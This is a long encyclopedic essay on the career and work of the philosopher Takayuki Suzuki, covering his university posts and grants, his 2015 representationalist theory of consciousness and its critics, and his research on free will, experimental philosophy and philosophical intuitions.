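# Takayuki Suzuki (鈴木貴之), philosopher of mind at the University of Tokyo: career and work

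## Education, university posts and fields of work

Takayuki Suzuki (鈴木貴之) is a Japanese philosopher of mind. He is a professor at the University of Tokyo's Graduate School of Arts and Sciences, on the Komaba campus, and previously taught at Nanzan University, a private Catholic university in Nagoya. His 2015 book is about consciousness. He has also worked on free will, psychiatry, the methods of philosophy and, since 2018, artificial intelligence. Most of his writing is in Japanese.

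### Analytic philosophy, philosophy of mind and naturalism

Suzuki belongs to the analytic tradition, which grew out of work on logic and language around the start of the twentieth century and now prevails in the English-speaking world. Analytic philosophers tend to take one problem at a time. They set out the premises of an argument, propose a definition, and then look for counterexamples. Suppose someone defines knowledge as a true belief held for good reasons. A person who glances at a stopped clock just when it happens to show the right time has a true belief and a decent reason for it, but most people hesitate to call that knowledge, so the definition needs to be revised. In Japan, analytic philosophy exists alongside a long tradition of scholarship on Kant, Husserl and other European philosophers, which puts much more of its effort into close reading of texts.

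Philosophy of mind is the study of what minds are. Its central problem is the mind–body problem. In the symposium paper *物的一元論への代替案の可能性* (The Possibility of Alternatives to Materialistic Monism), Suzuki describes this as the question of how mind relates to matter, and to the brain in particular. He writes that the standard position today is physical monism, the view that the world contains only physical things and that minds are somehow among them. Its traditional rival is dualism, the view that mind and matter are two different kinds of thing.

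Suzuki gives a historical explanation for why so many philosophers start from monism. Chemical change and life both once looked mysterious, but over a few hundred years scientists found that they could understand both within the ordinary scientific picture of the world. Philosophers expect the same to happen with the mind. They call finding a place for the mind in the physical world "naturalizing" it. This project is based on naturalism, the view that everything, including minds, can be understood within the picture of the world given by natural science. The argument extrapolates from past successes, so it makes naturalism a reasonable position without showing that it will succeed.

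Suzuki concedes that naturalizing the mind is also far too vague a task to take on whole. Philosophers therefore work on particular features of the mind, chiefly intentionality and consciousness. Intentionality is the property by which one thing stands for another, as a thought about Nagoya stands for the city. It looks like a kind of function, and there is some hope of explaining it through causes and effects. Consciousness is harder to explain because nobody has an obvious way to break down the subjective, felt quality of an experience into functions and causes.

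### Study and the doctorate

There is little evidence about Suzuki's education. According to Tokyo Forum's *SUZUKI Takayuki* (2021), a two-sentence speaker profile for a conference that December, he completed the doctoral course in Multidisciplinary Sciences at the University of Tokyo's Graduate School of Arts and Sciences "without degree". However, the next sentence credits him with a PhD, specializing in philosophy of mind.

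In Japan, a student can finish a doctoral course without receiving a doctorate, which looks like a mistake to readers used to American or British universities. The course normally lasts three years, during which the student earns credits and works under a supervisor, but the degree requires a thesis that the examiners accept. Humanities students have often earned all the credits without finishing a thesis. They then left, recorded the course as finished "with credits obtained" (単位取得), and looked for teaching jobs, which for a long time did not require a doctorate. Some submitted a thesis years later. A former student can do this by returning to the old graduate school, or through a separate route that lets Japanese universities award a doctorate for a thesis by someone who is not enrolled.

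Two other careers show that an academic can finish a doctoral course without receiving a doctorate at the time. According to 國學院大學北海道短期大学部 (2026), an associate professor of philosophy at Kokugakuin University's junior college in Hokkaido finished the doctoral course in sociology at Hitotsubashi University with credits only, and lists two master's degrees and no doctorate. The historian Jun Suzuki, whose work is unconnected to the philosopher's, finished his doctoral course in March 1992 and received his doctorate in March 1995, according to the University of Tokyo's *鈴木 淳*. By then he had been a research assistant at the university for two years and had become an associate professor there in 1994.

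Takayuki Suzuki most likely also completed his doctoral course before receiving the degree. The Tokyo Forum profile does not give the doctorate's date, thesis title, examiners or awarding university, and it does not mention undergraduate study. He held a PhD by December 2021, but it is unclear whether he already had it when he began teaching at Nanzan.

### From Nanzan to Tokyo

The record of Suzuki's posts is better, and comes mainly from *Suzuki Takayuki*, his entry in KAKEN. KAKEN is the public database of Grants-in-Aid for Scientific Research, Japan's main system of competitive public research funding. It takes affiliations from grant records, so its years show when he held a post but may not show when he started it. The years are fiscal years, which in Japan run from April to March.

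The affiliation list first shows Suzuki as a lecturer in Nanzan's Faculty of Humanities, in 2006 and 2007. It has no entry for 2008 or 2009, although he belonged to two research teams whose grants started in 2008. He is listed as an associate professor at Nanzan from 2010 to 2015, so he was promoted sometime between 2007 and 2010. He is listed as a full professor for 2016.

From fiscal 2017, KAKEN lists him as an associate professor again, now at the University of Tokyo, in the graduate school where he had been a doctoral student. Two grants he began in 2016 list both universities as host institutions, which suggests that he took the projects with him when he moved.

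The date of Suzuki's promotion to professor at Tokyo is less clear, but he was still an associate professor around the end of January 2022. KAKEN lists him as associate professor from 2017 to 2021 and as professor from 2020 onwards, so the two ranks overlap for two years. Tokyo Forum listed him as associate professor for a session on December 3, 2021. The final report on a publicly funded project that ran until March 2022, *人と情報テクノロジーの共生のための人工知能の哲学 2.0 の構築* (Building a Philosophy of Artificial Intelligence 2.0 for the Coexistence of People and Information Technology), also lists him as associate professor, both on the cover and in the staff table. The report describes a January 2022 symposium in the past tense and an interview planned for February as still to come, so its text dates from around the end of January.

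KAKEN's 2020 date for Suzuki's professorship probably comes from a team project he belonged to from fiscal 2020 to fiscal 2023. If he was promoted during the project and KAKEN applied his new title to all of it, the title would be dated back to 2020. In that case, he became professor after early 2022 and before the grant ended in March 2024, but this is an inference that no appointment notice confirms. The page for his talk in *Updating Philosophy of Artificial Intelligence in the Age of Deep Learning and LLM*, which KAKEN dates to 2024, gives his title as "Prof", but English-speaking hosts use that title loosely. The Japanese version of his KAKEN entry, *鈴木 貴之*, is firmer evidence, since it listed professor as his current post in 2025.

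### Seventeen grants, 2006 to 2028

KAKEN lists seventeen grants involving Suzuki from 2006 to 2028, nine of them with him as principal investigator. Applicants have to say in advance what they want to find out, so the titles of those nine give a fairly good chronological outline of his interests.

| Fiscal years | Title | University |
|---|---|---|
| 2006–2007 | 神経倫理学を中心とした哲学的自然主義における価値の問題の基礎的研究 (Basic Research on the Problem of Value in Philosophical Naturalism, Centred on Neuroethics) | Nanzan |
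| 2010–2012 | 神経哲学的な研究手法による意識の表象理論の妥当性の検討 (Neurophilosophical Assessment of the Representational Theory of Consciousness) | Nanzan |
| 2013–2015 | 自由意志と道徳的責任の判断にかんする心理的メカニズムの実験哲学研究 (Experimental Philosophical Study on How We Judge Free Will and Moral Responsibility) | Nanzan |
| 2016–2018 | 現代精神医学の理論的基礎に関する哲学研究 (A Philosophical Study of Theoretical Foundation of Modern Psychiatry) | Nanzan, Tokyo |
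| 2016–2019 | 哲学的知識の本性と哲学方法論に関するメタ哲学研究 (Metaphilosophical Studies on Philosophical Knowledge and Methodology) | Nanzan, Tokyo |
| 2019–2022 | 分析哲学の研究手法を用いた精神医学の理論的基礎の確立 (Philosophical Study of Theoretical Foundations of Psychiatry) | Tokyo |
| 2022–2024 | 分析哲学における新たな哲学方法論の可能性の検討 (A Study of New Methodologies in Analytic Philosophy) | Tokyo |
| 2025–2027 | 概念工学の原理と実践に関する基礎理論の確立 (A Study on Theoretical Basis and Practices of Conceptual Engineering) | Tokyo |
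| 2026–2028 | 人工知能を理解するための理論的枠組みの確立を目的とした人工知能の哲学の展開 (Developing the Philosophy of Artificial Intelligence to Establish a Theoretical Framework for Understanding It) | Tokyo |

Neuroethics covers the moral questions that brain research raises and what that research might show about morality. The first grant funded work on neuroethics that started from a problem within naturalism, which is how values fit in if natural science describes everything there is. The representational theory of consciousness, the topic of the second, holds that what an experience represents determines what it is like. Experimental philosophers use surveys and experiments to study the intuitive judgments on which philosophical arguments rely, such as the judgment about the stopped clock. Metaphilosophy is philosophy about philosophy, and conceptual engineering is the project of assessing and improving concepts instead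 of only describing how people use them.

The focus of Suzuki's grants changed around 2016. Earlier grants dealt in turn with value, consciousness and free will, all standard problems for a naturalist. From 2016 he pursued research on both psychiatry and how philosophers ought to work, and the latter has continued through his 2022 and 2025 grants. Naturalism remains part of his work and is the first keyword KAKEN lists for the projects he has led.

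The other eight grants went to teams led by other people. Two began in 2008, one for a neuroethics project under Yoshiyuki Hirono at the University of Tokyo and one for an anthropological study of the embodied mind under Kazuyoshi Sugawara at Kyoto University. A third, on moral and social cognition, ran from 2014 to 2017 under Yukihiro Nobuhara at Tokyo. Suzuki had therefore worked with Tokyo groups for years before he took a post there. After the move, he joined Naoya Fujikawa's project on the concept of meaning in the language sciences (2019–2022) and Koji Ota's project on the concept of free will, which runs until 2026. The remaining three, from 2020 on, are led by Kaori Karasawa at Tokyo. Two are in social psychology and deal with how people perceive minds and make moral judgments, and the third is an exploratory study of responsible governance.

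The list is an incomplete guide to Suzuki's interests in two ways. KAKEN's list of publications omits his book on consciousness, ぼくらが原子の集まりなら、なぜ痛みや悲しみを感じるのだろう (If We Are Collections of Atoms, Why Do We Feel Pain and Sadness?), which Keiso Shobo published in 2015, according to Naoki Usui's review, *書評 鈴木貴之著『ぼくらが原子の集まりなら、なぜ痛みや悲しみを感じるのだろう』*. The table also omits the artificial intelligence project whose final report helped to date the professorship, because a different public programme funded it. That project began in October 2018, so anyone who relied on the grant titles would date Suzuki's work on AI to 2026, almost eight years late.

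The 71-entry publications list also includes repeats and work by colleagues. A 2009 article, 脳科学と自由意志 (Brain Science and Free Will), appears three times. KAKEN also lists work by other members of shared projects, several of whom are also called Suzuki.

Takayuki Suzuki is most easily confused with Makoto Suzuki (鈴木真), also a philosopher and a naturalist of a sort. KAKEN's *SUZUKI MAKOTO* lists Makoto as a lecturer in the same faculty at Nanzan in 2013 and 2014. Nagoya University's *SUZUKI Makoto* (2025) lists his interests as naturalistic approaches to normativity, well-being and population ethics, and his doctorate as from Ohio State University in 2007. Takayuki Suzuki's entry includes Makoto's 2016 article on disagreements about value and his talk that year in Seoul on moral realism, as well as a 2024 article on narrative and the meaning of life by Ikuro Suzuki (鈴木生郎).

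The most likely error is to credit Takayuki Suzuki with a 2022 paper in the *Journal for General Philosophy of Science* on how visual consciousness is distributed across the animal kingdom. Daichi G. Suzuki wrote that paper with Koji Ota and Senji Tanaka. Takayuki Suzuki published his own paper on consciousness that year, in Japanese, in the *Annals of the Japan Association for Philosophy of Science*.

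## The 2015 book on consciousness and the papers that followed it

In the 2015 book, subtitled 意識のハード・プロブレムに挑む (Taking On the Hard Problem of Consciousness), Suzuki defends a version of the representational theory of consciousness, the subject of his 2010 grant. Usui, who reviewed the book in 2016 for 社会と倫理 (Society and Ethics), a Nanzan University journal, reconstructs its argument with page references and asks whether its most unusual conclusion follows.

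### The hard problem

When someone looks at a ripe tomato, light from it reaches the retina, cells in the visual cortex fire, and the person sees red. The redness the person notices is an example of qualia, the felt qualities of experience. Neuroscientists already know roughly which parts of the brain are active when people see colours. In the symposium paper on alternatives to monism, Suzuki points out that even a complete table of such correlations would not explain why this brain activity goes with this experience, which is the question known as the hard problem.

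Suzuki asks only why the experience of red occurs when certain brain activity does. Asking why the brain activity causes the experience would assume that the two are separate things, which a physicalist denies. "Physicalism" is the book's word for what the symposium paper calls "physical monism".

Two well-known arguments suggest that nobody could ever answer this. David Chalmers, the philosopher who named the hard problem, asks us to imagine a being whose brain is in exactly the same state as the brain of the person looking at the tomato, but who has no experience of colour. Philosophers call such a being a zombie. If the idea makes sense, brain activity and experience have no necessary connection, and brain activity cannot explain why there is an experience.

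Frank Jackson's knowledge argument concerns Mary, a scientist who has spent her life in a black-and-white room and has learned every physical fact about colour vision. It seems that she still would not know what it is like to see a red tomato. Suzuki writes that the simplest explanation for a gap between knowing the physical facts and knowing what the experience is like is that the two kinds of knowledge are about different things, so the experience is something other than the brain activity.

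Chalmers sorts the possible responses into types. A Type A physicalist rejects the arguments and tries to explain experience in physical terms. A Type B physicalist accepts that the explanation will always have a gap, but says that experience is brain activity and attributes the gap to the special concepts people use to think about their own experiences. Type C philosophers accept the arguments and give up physicalism. In a note to the symposium paper, Suzuki classes his book as Type A and adds that his approach differs somewhat from those of Fred Dretske and Michael Tye, two leading defenders of representational theories.

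### Minimal representationalism

About half of the book is a survey. Suzuki calls it an intermediate-level introduction, and in the first four chapters he works through the rival positions with a flowchart. It opens with Sherlock Holmes's line about eliminating the impossible, and the position that remains at the end is Suzuki's own, which he calls minimal representationalism (ミニマルな表象理論). Usui likes the survey as a textbook but warns that it can hide the positive case for Suzuki's theory, which comes in chapters 5 to 7.

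That case starts from an observation that philosophers call the transparency of experience. When people looking at the tomato try to attend to their experience instead, they seem to find only the tomato, with its redness and round shape. Gilbert Harman made the point in a 1990 paper, which Suzuki translated into Japanese for an anthology published in 2004. Suzuki concludes that qualia are properties of the things an experience represents, not of the experience itself. A naturalist therefore does not need to find anything red in the brain. The remaining task is to explain how a brain state can represent a tomato as red, and a naturalist has some hope of explaining representation.

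A painting of a tomato also represents a tomato, though, and paintings have no experiences. Suzuki distinguishes the representations in a perceiver by calling them "original" (本来的表象), meaning that they represent things without the help of any other representation. A painting is presumably not original in this sense, because it depends on the minds of the people who look at it.

Original representations are useful to animals. A creature that responds only to stimulation at the surface of its body can do little about a predator until the predator arrives. If the creature can turn that stimulation into internal states that represent distant things, it can run away early or walk across a room to a tomato.

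On this account of what the representations are for, an animal with finite cognitive capacity needs to sort things in ways that help it survive, and does not need an accurate copy of the physical properties around it. Human vision groups a tomato, a drop of blood and a patch of light on a screen as red, although the physics differs in each case. Suzuki accepts the consequence that the content of an experience depends on the point of view of the organism that has it.

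He then claims that original representation and conscious experience are the same thing, which is how he explains why brain states and experiences go together. When a person looks at the tomato, their brain state represents it in the original way, and seeing red consists in representing it that way. If he is right, there is no separate experience that needs to be linked to the representation. A creature with the same brain in the same surroundings would have the same original representations, so it would see red and would not be a zombie.

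In chapter 7, Suzuki's reply to the Mary argument relies on a distinction between perception and thought. Usui praises the reply but doesn't explain it. The distinction suggests that Suzuki may argue that Mary's books give her thoughts about red, but that thinking can't put her visual system into the state of representing a red tomato. On this reading, when she leaves the room she gains a new way of representing a colour she already knew about, which is not evidence of a non-physical fact.

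The claim that original representation is experience also faces a more empirical challenge, because any original representation without experience would refute it. Neurology offers some possible examples. People with blindsight, for instance, have damage to the visual cortex and say they see nothing in part of their visual field, yet they can often point to objects there. Suzuki discusses blindsight, damage to the brain's ventral visual pathway and priming, and argues that the findings are consistent with his theory. Usui counts these pages among the best in the book. They also come closest to the "neurophilosophical" work that the 2010 grant paid for.

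Some representationalists identify the redness of a tomato with a physical property of its surface, such as the way it reflects light. Suzuki cannot, because he holds that original representations do not copy physical properties. In chapter 6 he says that an organism with original representations experiences properties that are irreducible to the physical properties of objects. He still considers himself a physicalist. He holds that natural science can make sense of such an organism living among physical things, and that once it exists, the irreducible properties exist too, as new constituents of the physical world. It seems to follow that ripe fruit was not red until something evolved that could see it as red, although it had reflected light long before then.

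### Is the tomato really red?

Usui's main objection is to this last step, and it relies on a comparison with a view called figurative projectivism. A figurative projectivist agrees that the experience represents the tomato as red but says that neither the tomato nor anything else is red. On this view, the visual system tracks a jumble of physical properties and systematically misrepresents them as one simple quality. The mistake is useful because it lets animals tell things apart and escape predators.

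This is very close to Suzuki's theory. Both say that qualia are properties of represented objects, that an organism's needs determine what its experiences represent, and that there is a gap between the redness people experience and the physical properties of a tomato. They disagree about whether the tomato has that redness. Suzuki thinks it does, whereas Wayne Wright, a projectivist whom Usui quotes, thinks that tomatoes could have been red if the laws of microphysics had been different, but are not red in the actual world.

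Usui does not defend projectivism, but thinks it is the most that Suzuki's premises support. The way an animal uses its limited senses may well determine what its experiences represent, but the claim that it also determines what the world contains seems to need a further premise.

Suzuki defends his view by appealing to people's strong and natural intuition that the properties of outside things show up in experience. He argues in the book that, without the irreducible properties, a philosopher has to give up either this intuition or physicalism. Usui grants that projectivists give up the intuition. But if Suzuki's premises lead only as far as projectivism, he has to give it up too. And if he adds irreducible properties to the world just to protect the intuition, the addition is ad hoc.

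Suzuki can best respond here with his account of when an original representation is correct, which sets two tests. The first is consistency, meaning that the tomato looks the same to one person on repeated viewings and to everyone with the same kind of visual system. Under the second, a representation is mistaken if a different one would have allowed better-adapted behaviour. Seeing the tomato as red passes both tests. Projectivists, however, accept that colour vision is shared and useful, and still call it an error. Suzuki therefore seems to need a further premise about truth, that for this kind of representation, being correct is nothing more than being shared and useful. Usui's objection succeeds unless Suzuki adds that premise, on which the tomato is red and the charge of ad hocness is much weaker.

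Usui also objects to the flowchart, in which Suzuki presents representational theories as an alternative to Type B physicalism. Jackson and Tye have held similar representational theories, but one commentator counts Jackson as Type A and Tye as Type B. Usui thinks the real rival to a representational theory is the view that experiences have felt qualities beyond what they represent. Suzuki does discuss that view, but Usui finds the discussion too brief. Because Suzuki argues by elimination, a flaw in his list of options would weaken his argument.

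Suzuki does not seem to have published a reply. KAKEN's list of his work contains none, although the list is incomplete. It does include a closely related talk, 自然主義者が物理主義者となるべき理由 (Why Naturalists Should Be Physicalists), which he gave to Japan's Philosophy of Science Society in November 2016.

Before Usui, Hiroyuki Hattori had also questioned whether Suzuki had really solved the hard problem, in the title of a January 2016 review of the book in another Nanzan journal. In a twenty-page critical notice, *What Is It Like to Be a Physicalist?*, Ota (2019) questions how far Suzuki's position satisfies the core theses of physicalism and finds a significant tension between physicalism and the phenomenal principle. According to the usual version of this principle, if something looks red to you, you are aware of something that is red. The principle is related to, but stricter than, the intuition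 that Suzuki wants to protect.

Whether the book is physicalist depends a good deal on how physicalism is defined. Suzuki defines it as the view that everything in the world can be understood within the framework of natural science. He can argue that his irreducible properties meet that standard, because science can describe the conditions under which they arise. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science uses a more demanding definition, that everything is physical in some fundamental sense. A redness that cannot be reduced to any physical property of the tomato is harder to reconcile with that definition.

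Hallucinations are a further difficulty. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Representational Theories of Consciousness* (2000) explains, a mental state can represent something unreal, such as Pegasus. Someone who hallucinates a tomato is aware of redness, but there is no tomato to be red. Shinozaki (2022), in *意識の表象理論における例化の問題* (The Instantiation Problem in Representational Theories of Consciousness), argues that if representationalists cannot solve this problem, they should deny that qualia exist instead of trying to reduce them to something physical. Shinozaki discusses representational theories in general, but the problem is at least as difficult for Suzuki, who holds that the redness is in the world.

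Some philosophers would reject the argument's first step. Papineau, in *Précis of The Metaphysics of Sensory Experience*, holds that sensory experiences are intrinsic states of people, with no essential relation to any further objects or properties, so the felt redness is a feature of the perceiver. Takuya Niikawa (2021), in *なぜ素朴実在論なのか？* (Why Naive Realism?), defends the opposite extreme, that things in the world such as trees and coffee cups themselves appear in experience. Both views have to account for the fact that when we attend to our experience, we seem to be attending to the tomato. Usui notes that philosophers still disagree about what exactly that fact is and how much it supports representationalism.

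### The papers of 2022 and after

In *The Evolutionary Origins of Consciousness*, published in the *Annals of the Japan Association for Philosophy of Science*, Suzuki (2022) returned to the hard problem, this time through evolution. He examines a book by the psychiatrist and neurologist Todd Feinberg and the biologist Jon Mallatt, who had written two books on the subject. According to Blackmore (2016), in *Untestable claims and the evolution of consciousness*, they claim in the earlier book to have bridged the gap between mind and brain by finding the basic requirements for consciousness and tracing when animals first met them, between 560 and 520 million years ago. In the preface to the later book, published in Japanese by Suzuki's own publisher, Keiso Shobo (勁草書房, 2020), they say they are now turning to what consciousness is.

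Suzuki concludes that they do not seem to offer a new and plausible solution to the hard problem, but he calls studying the evolutionary origins of consciousness one of the most promising strategies for naturalizing it. This fits the 2015 book well, because if experience is a kind of representation that lets animals act on distant things, biologists can look for when it first evolved. Knowing when it evolved would not by itself explain why the first such animal felt anything.

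He belonged to an Evolution of Consciousness Study Group, which Yuichi Amitani thanks in the same volume of the *Annals*. Its other members included his critic Koji Ota, Daichi G. Suzuki and Senji Tanaka. These three wrote that year's paper on visual consciousness in animals. Also in 2022, Takayuki Suzuki contributed to 認知科学講座2 心と脳 (Lectures in Cognitive Science 2: Mind and Brain), a University of Tokyo Press volume. KAKEN lists him as one of its nine authors but does not give chapter titles, so the entry does not show whether his views had changed.

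The symposium paper is more informative. It is undated but acknowledges a grant that began in fiscal 2022. In it, Suzuki discusses the Type C positions, which have attracted new interest as physicalists have struggled with the hard problem. Property dualists add basic mental properties to the basic physical ones. Panpsychists say that every basic entity, including the particles in a tomato, has both mental and physical properties. Neutral monists start from properties that are neither mental nor physical and hope to derive both.

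Suzuki's main objection to panpsychism is what Chalmers calls the combination problem, which is how the experiences of particles could add up to a person's experience. Rocks and desks also consist of many particles, and nobody thinks a desk is a single subject. Suzuki asks whether every tiny subject in a person would have to see orange for the person to see orange, or whether it would be enough if some saw yellow and others saw red. Panpsychists also have no account of why colours have a structure in which red is opposed to green and blue to yellow. Chalmers himself points out that a zombie argument works against panpsychism too, since one can imagine a being with the same particles and the same tiny experiences as a person but without the person's experience of red.

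Panpsychists can answer that human experience emerges from the tiny experiences, though nobody can derive it from them. Suzuki replies that this leaves the emergence as a brute fact instead of explaining it. If brute emergence is allowed, he adds, human experience might as well emerge from ordinary physical properties, and there is no need to posit the tiny experiences.

This is a good argument, but it also bears on his own book. The irreducible redness in the 2015 book also appears in the world once matter is organized in the right way. Suzuki could say that the nature of representation explains why it appears, so its appearance is not a brute fact. Usui asked whether it does explain this, but the symposium paper does not address the question or mention the irreducible properties.

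Suzuki also argues that the alternatives leave consciousness without a purpose. Mammals have experiences, as do many birds, fish and insects, while plants, rocks and rivers presumably have none. If that is roughly right, he argues, experience is closely connected with acting in an environment, and it makes little sense to attribute it to quarks. He keeps this view from the 2015 book.

He is more modest about solutions than he was in 2015. He writes that consciousness has to be explained by something that is not consciousness, so some gap seems unavoidable on any theory. He now defends physicalism on the ground that it can at least propose systematic answers. A functionalist, who defines mental states by what they do, can say that seeing red is a functional state, that a certain brain activity realizes that state, and that this is why the experience and the brain activity occur together. Suzuki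 says the important point is that physicalists can offer such an answer, whether or not it is correct. Panpsychists can borrow the functionalist's answer, but then the two views differ only about the material that carries out the functions. Otherwise they have to find some other kind of explanation, and he does not see one.

The paper ends with questions that he thinks a theory of consciousness should be able to answer. Does a paramecium have experiences, and if so, what are they like? When does a fetus start to have them? Does the dim corner of a white wall look grey, or white and badly lit? When a sommelier learns to tell wines apart, does the taste of wine change, and does the taste of chocolate change too? Suzuki admits that nobody knows how to check the answers to some of these questions. But he writes that a theory that offers no answers may not be a theory of consciousness at all,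 and that both physicalists and their critics may not yet have addressed the central problem.

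## Free will, experimental philosophy and psychiatry

Suzuki came to free will through the question of punishment. Many people think an offender deserves punishment only if the crime was a free act. If neuroscientists can trace the crime to events in the offender's brain, the act may seem unfree and the punishment unjust. Suzuki took up the subject in 神経科学と刑罰 (Neuroscience and Punishment), a 2007 paper funded by his first grant. According to KAKEN's summary of that grant, he later concluded that advances in neuroscience could fundamentally change criminal justice and shake the common-sense view of freedom and responsibility. The newspaper Asahi Shimbun covered a talk he gave on this in November 2007. He also lectured on neuroethics to Nanzan undergraduates, apparently a first in Japan.

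### The 2009 argument

Whether neuroscience threatens free will depends partly on what free will is. Determinism is the view that earlier events and the laws of nature fix everything that happens, including every decision. Compatibilists think people can be free even if determinism is true, for instance when they act on their own reasons and nobody forces them. Libertarians about free will think people are free and determinism is therefore false.

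In *Brain Science and Free Will*, Suzuki (2009) grants that brain scientists can show that deterministic brain processes cause our acts and that unconscious processes often influence them, but he denies that these facts alone rule out free will. Compatibilists already accept that acts have causes, so finding those causes in the brain changes little without a further argument that a caused act cannot be free.

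He still thinks the research matters because, together with other biological and behavioural sciences, it supplies data that seem to pose a problem for compatibilists. If psychologists found that the reasons people give for their choices often had little to do with what led them to choose, acting on one's own reasons would be rarer than it seems. Suzuki concludes that compatibilists have to revise the common-sense concept of free will, whether or not they think mental states reduce to brain states. He thinks neither conceptual analysis nor empirical research can settle the problem alone.

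The concession about determinism may go too far. Much of the debate goes back to experiments by the physiologist Benjamin Libet in the 1980s, in which an electrical signal in the brain preceded people's conscious will to act. Hidenori Suzuki (2012), a different philosopher, argues that the result can be interpreted in several ways, depending on one's assumptions about free will and about mind and brain. He would rather researchers studied deliberation than the momentary decision to move. *Does Neuroscience Leave Room for Free Will?* (2018) poses a more direct challenge, arguing that physical processes are not fully deterministic and that this leaves room for beliefs and intentions to make a real difference to decisions. Fischborn denies that Libet-style experiments threaten libertarian free will by supporting determinism, but also denies that only fundamental physics could establish the relevant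 kind of determinism.

These doubts do not weaken the first half of Takayuki Suzuki's argument. If brain scientists have not shown that our acts are determined, they have even less of a case against free will. The second half is more vulnerable, because compatibilists need to revise common sense only if the science contradicts some part of it, and that depends on what ordinary people believe. By July 2011 Suzuki was asking ordinary people about their beliefs.

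### Asking people instead of guessing

The surveys belong to experimental philosophy, the subject of 実験哲学入門 (An Introduction to Experimental Philosophy), which Suzuki edited for Keiso Shobo in 2020. In *Zikken Tetsugaku Nyumon*, an English notice of the book, Suzuki (2020) calls it the first Japanese book on the topic. His co-authors were the philosophers Masashi Kasaki, Yu Izumi, Koji Ota and Makoto Suzuki, and the social psychologist Kaori Karasawa. Six of its nine chapters present major studies on knowledge, language, free will, action, normative ethics and metaethics. Another examines the methods from a social psychologist's perspective, and the last weighs the main criticisms. The book omits technical instruction in running surveys, partly because, as Suzuki admits in the preface, a team made up mainly of philosophers was not qualified to write it.

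In the opening chapter Suzuki explains that the surveys are meant to check whether other people share philosophers' intuitions. He uses "intuition" for a judgment about a case, such as the stopped clock, that a person makes without conscious reasoning. Philosophers have mostly consulted their own intuitions and assumed that other people agree. Frank Jackson, who devised the Mary argument, defended this habit in 1998. He wrote that he would run opinion surveys if he needed to, but that anyone who presents such cases to a class is already doing a little fieldwork and knows what most students will answer.

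Jonathan Weinberg, Shaun Nichols and Stephen Stich tested the assumption in 2001. They told students at Rutgers University about Charles, whose brain is rewired when a rock falls on his head. His beliefs about the temperature around him are always right after that, though he has no idea that anything has changed. Some weeks later he comes to believe that the room is at 21°C, and it is. The students had to choose whether he really knows this or only believes it. Of the 189 Western students, 61 (32 per cent) answered that he knows, compared with 3 of the 25 East Asian students (12 per cent).

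The researchers concluded that Western philosophers who build a theory of knowledge on their own intuitions are producing a Western theory rather than a universal one. The evidence for this is thin, because the East Asian group had only 25 students, and three more "he knows" answers would have doubled its figure to 24 per cent. Suzuki adds in a note that the difference disappeared when a malicious scientist did the rewiring instead of a rock, and that East Asian students were more willing than Western students to attribute knowledge in another case of the same kind as the stopped clock. He takes this as a sign that intuitions shift with small details, but the original difference could also have been partly noise, in which case we can learn much less from it about intuitions. Suzuki mentions that the study drew a good deal of criticism, but he thinks it was important mainly for showing that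 the old assumption needs testing.

Free will was an early topic for such surveys, which usually asked whether ordinary people are compatibilists. In 2007 Nichols and Joshua Knobe described a universe in which earlier events completely cause every decision. When they asked in general terms whether anyone there could be fully morally responsible, 86 per cent of participants said no. Other participants read about a man in that universe who kills his wife and children to be with his secretary, and 72 per cent held him fully responsible. *Experimental Philosophy and the Compatibility of Free Will and Determinism* (Cova and Kitano 2014) surveys the field. In his final report on his 2013 grant, in KAKEN, Suzuki describes the results up to then as contradictory.

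He thought that this research had neglected how people judge freedom and responsibility in everyday situations. In surveys in July 2011 and April 2012, he gave people a range of scenarios. Their judgments about whether someone acted freely were closely tied to their judgments about whether the person acted intentionally, but their judgments about responsibility were not closely tied to any one factor, including free will. This complicates the 2007 worry about punishment, because if people do not base judgments of responsibility on free will, evidence against free will may affect their practice of blaming less than philosophers expect.

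The grant paid for further analysis and more surveys, including one of Nanzan undergraduates in December 2014. KAKEN records a 2013 talk on the results that Suzuki gave with Koji Tsuchiya, a colleague at Nanzan. The factors behind praise, blame and responsibility varied between people, and the same person relied on different factors in different cases.

Suzuki also asked about the ability to do otherwise. Most people thought that a woman who steals a wallet, for example, could have acted differently if her state of mind or surroundings had been different. Few thought she could have acted differently with her mind, brain and surroundings exactly the same. Those few did not differ from the others in their judgments of particular acts or their general beliefs about free will.

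Libertarians usually need the stronger ability, so this result makes common sense seem closer to compatibilism than the 2009 paper implied. Suzuki still concluded in 2016 that philosophers would have to revise part of the common-sense framework, but his reasons seem to have changed. In 2009 he saw a conflict between common sense and science. The surveys suggested that common sense also lacks a consistent standard of its own, in which case a theory of free will cannot simply describe what people think.

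The evidence is thin, however. Suzuki gives no sample sizes or percentages in the final report, so it is hard to judge how significant the lack of a correlation is. He twice planned to write up the surveys for a journal, but the only article the report lists is about intuitions.

### Whether philosophers' intuitions are better

That article is 哲学における直観の信頼性 (The Reliability of Intuitions in Philosophy), published in 2016 in the annual of a regional philosophical society. In it, Suzuki considers two ways to defend intuitions against the survey findings and rejects both.

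One defence of intuition compares it with perception. On this view, people see that an act is wrong much as they see that a tomato is red, and an occasional illusion is no reason to distrust sight in general. In the 2020 book, Suzuki doubts that such a faculty exists, given what psychologists and neuroscientists now know about the mind. Others define an intuition by a special feeling of obviousness, but Suzuki questions whether there is such a feeling and whether people could reliably tell when they were having it.

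The other defence, which is the main objection to his position, appeals to expertise. Inarimori (2023), in *哲学者の直観は素人の直観より信頼できるのか* (Are Philosophers' Intuitions More Reliable Than Lay People's?), explains it by comparing philosophy with other fields. Nobody distrusts physics because untrained people do experiments badly, or legal scholars because lay people misjudge the law. Likewise, unstable answers from undergraduates may show nothing about philosophers. Inarimori's own defence of this view focuses on comprehension errors. Lay people may misread the scenarios and so answer about a different case from the one the philosopher had in mind.

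Suzuki had examined the expertise defence from 2013 on and found it hard to justify. His 2020 chapter contains one reason for doubt, since it implies that philosophical training can bias intuitions. He writes that researchers want intuitions free of theoretical bias because they want to use them to judge theories, but a utilitarian who thinks for a while about euthanasia will tend to give the utilitarian answer. Suzuki therefore suggests making people answer quickly, or asking people without a theory to defend, such as students who have never taken an ethics course.

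Philosophy also differs from physics because a physicist's skill shows in predictions that others can check, while no one has an independent way to check whether Charles knows the temperature. Inarimori's point about comprehension still holds, since philosophers are plausibly skilled at careful reading and surveys can test for that skill. But careful reading would only remove disagreements that come from misreading. When people understand a case equally well and still disagree, siding with the philosophers requires another reason.

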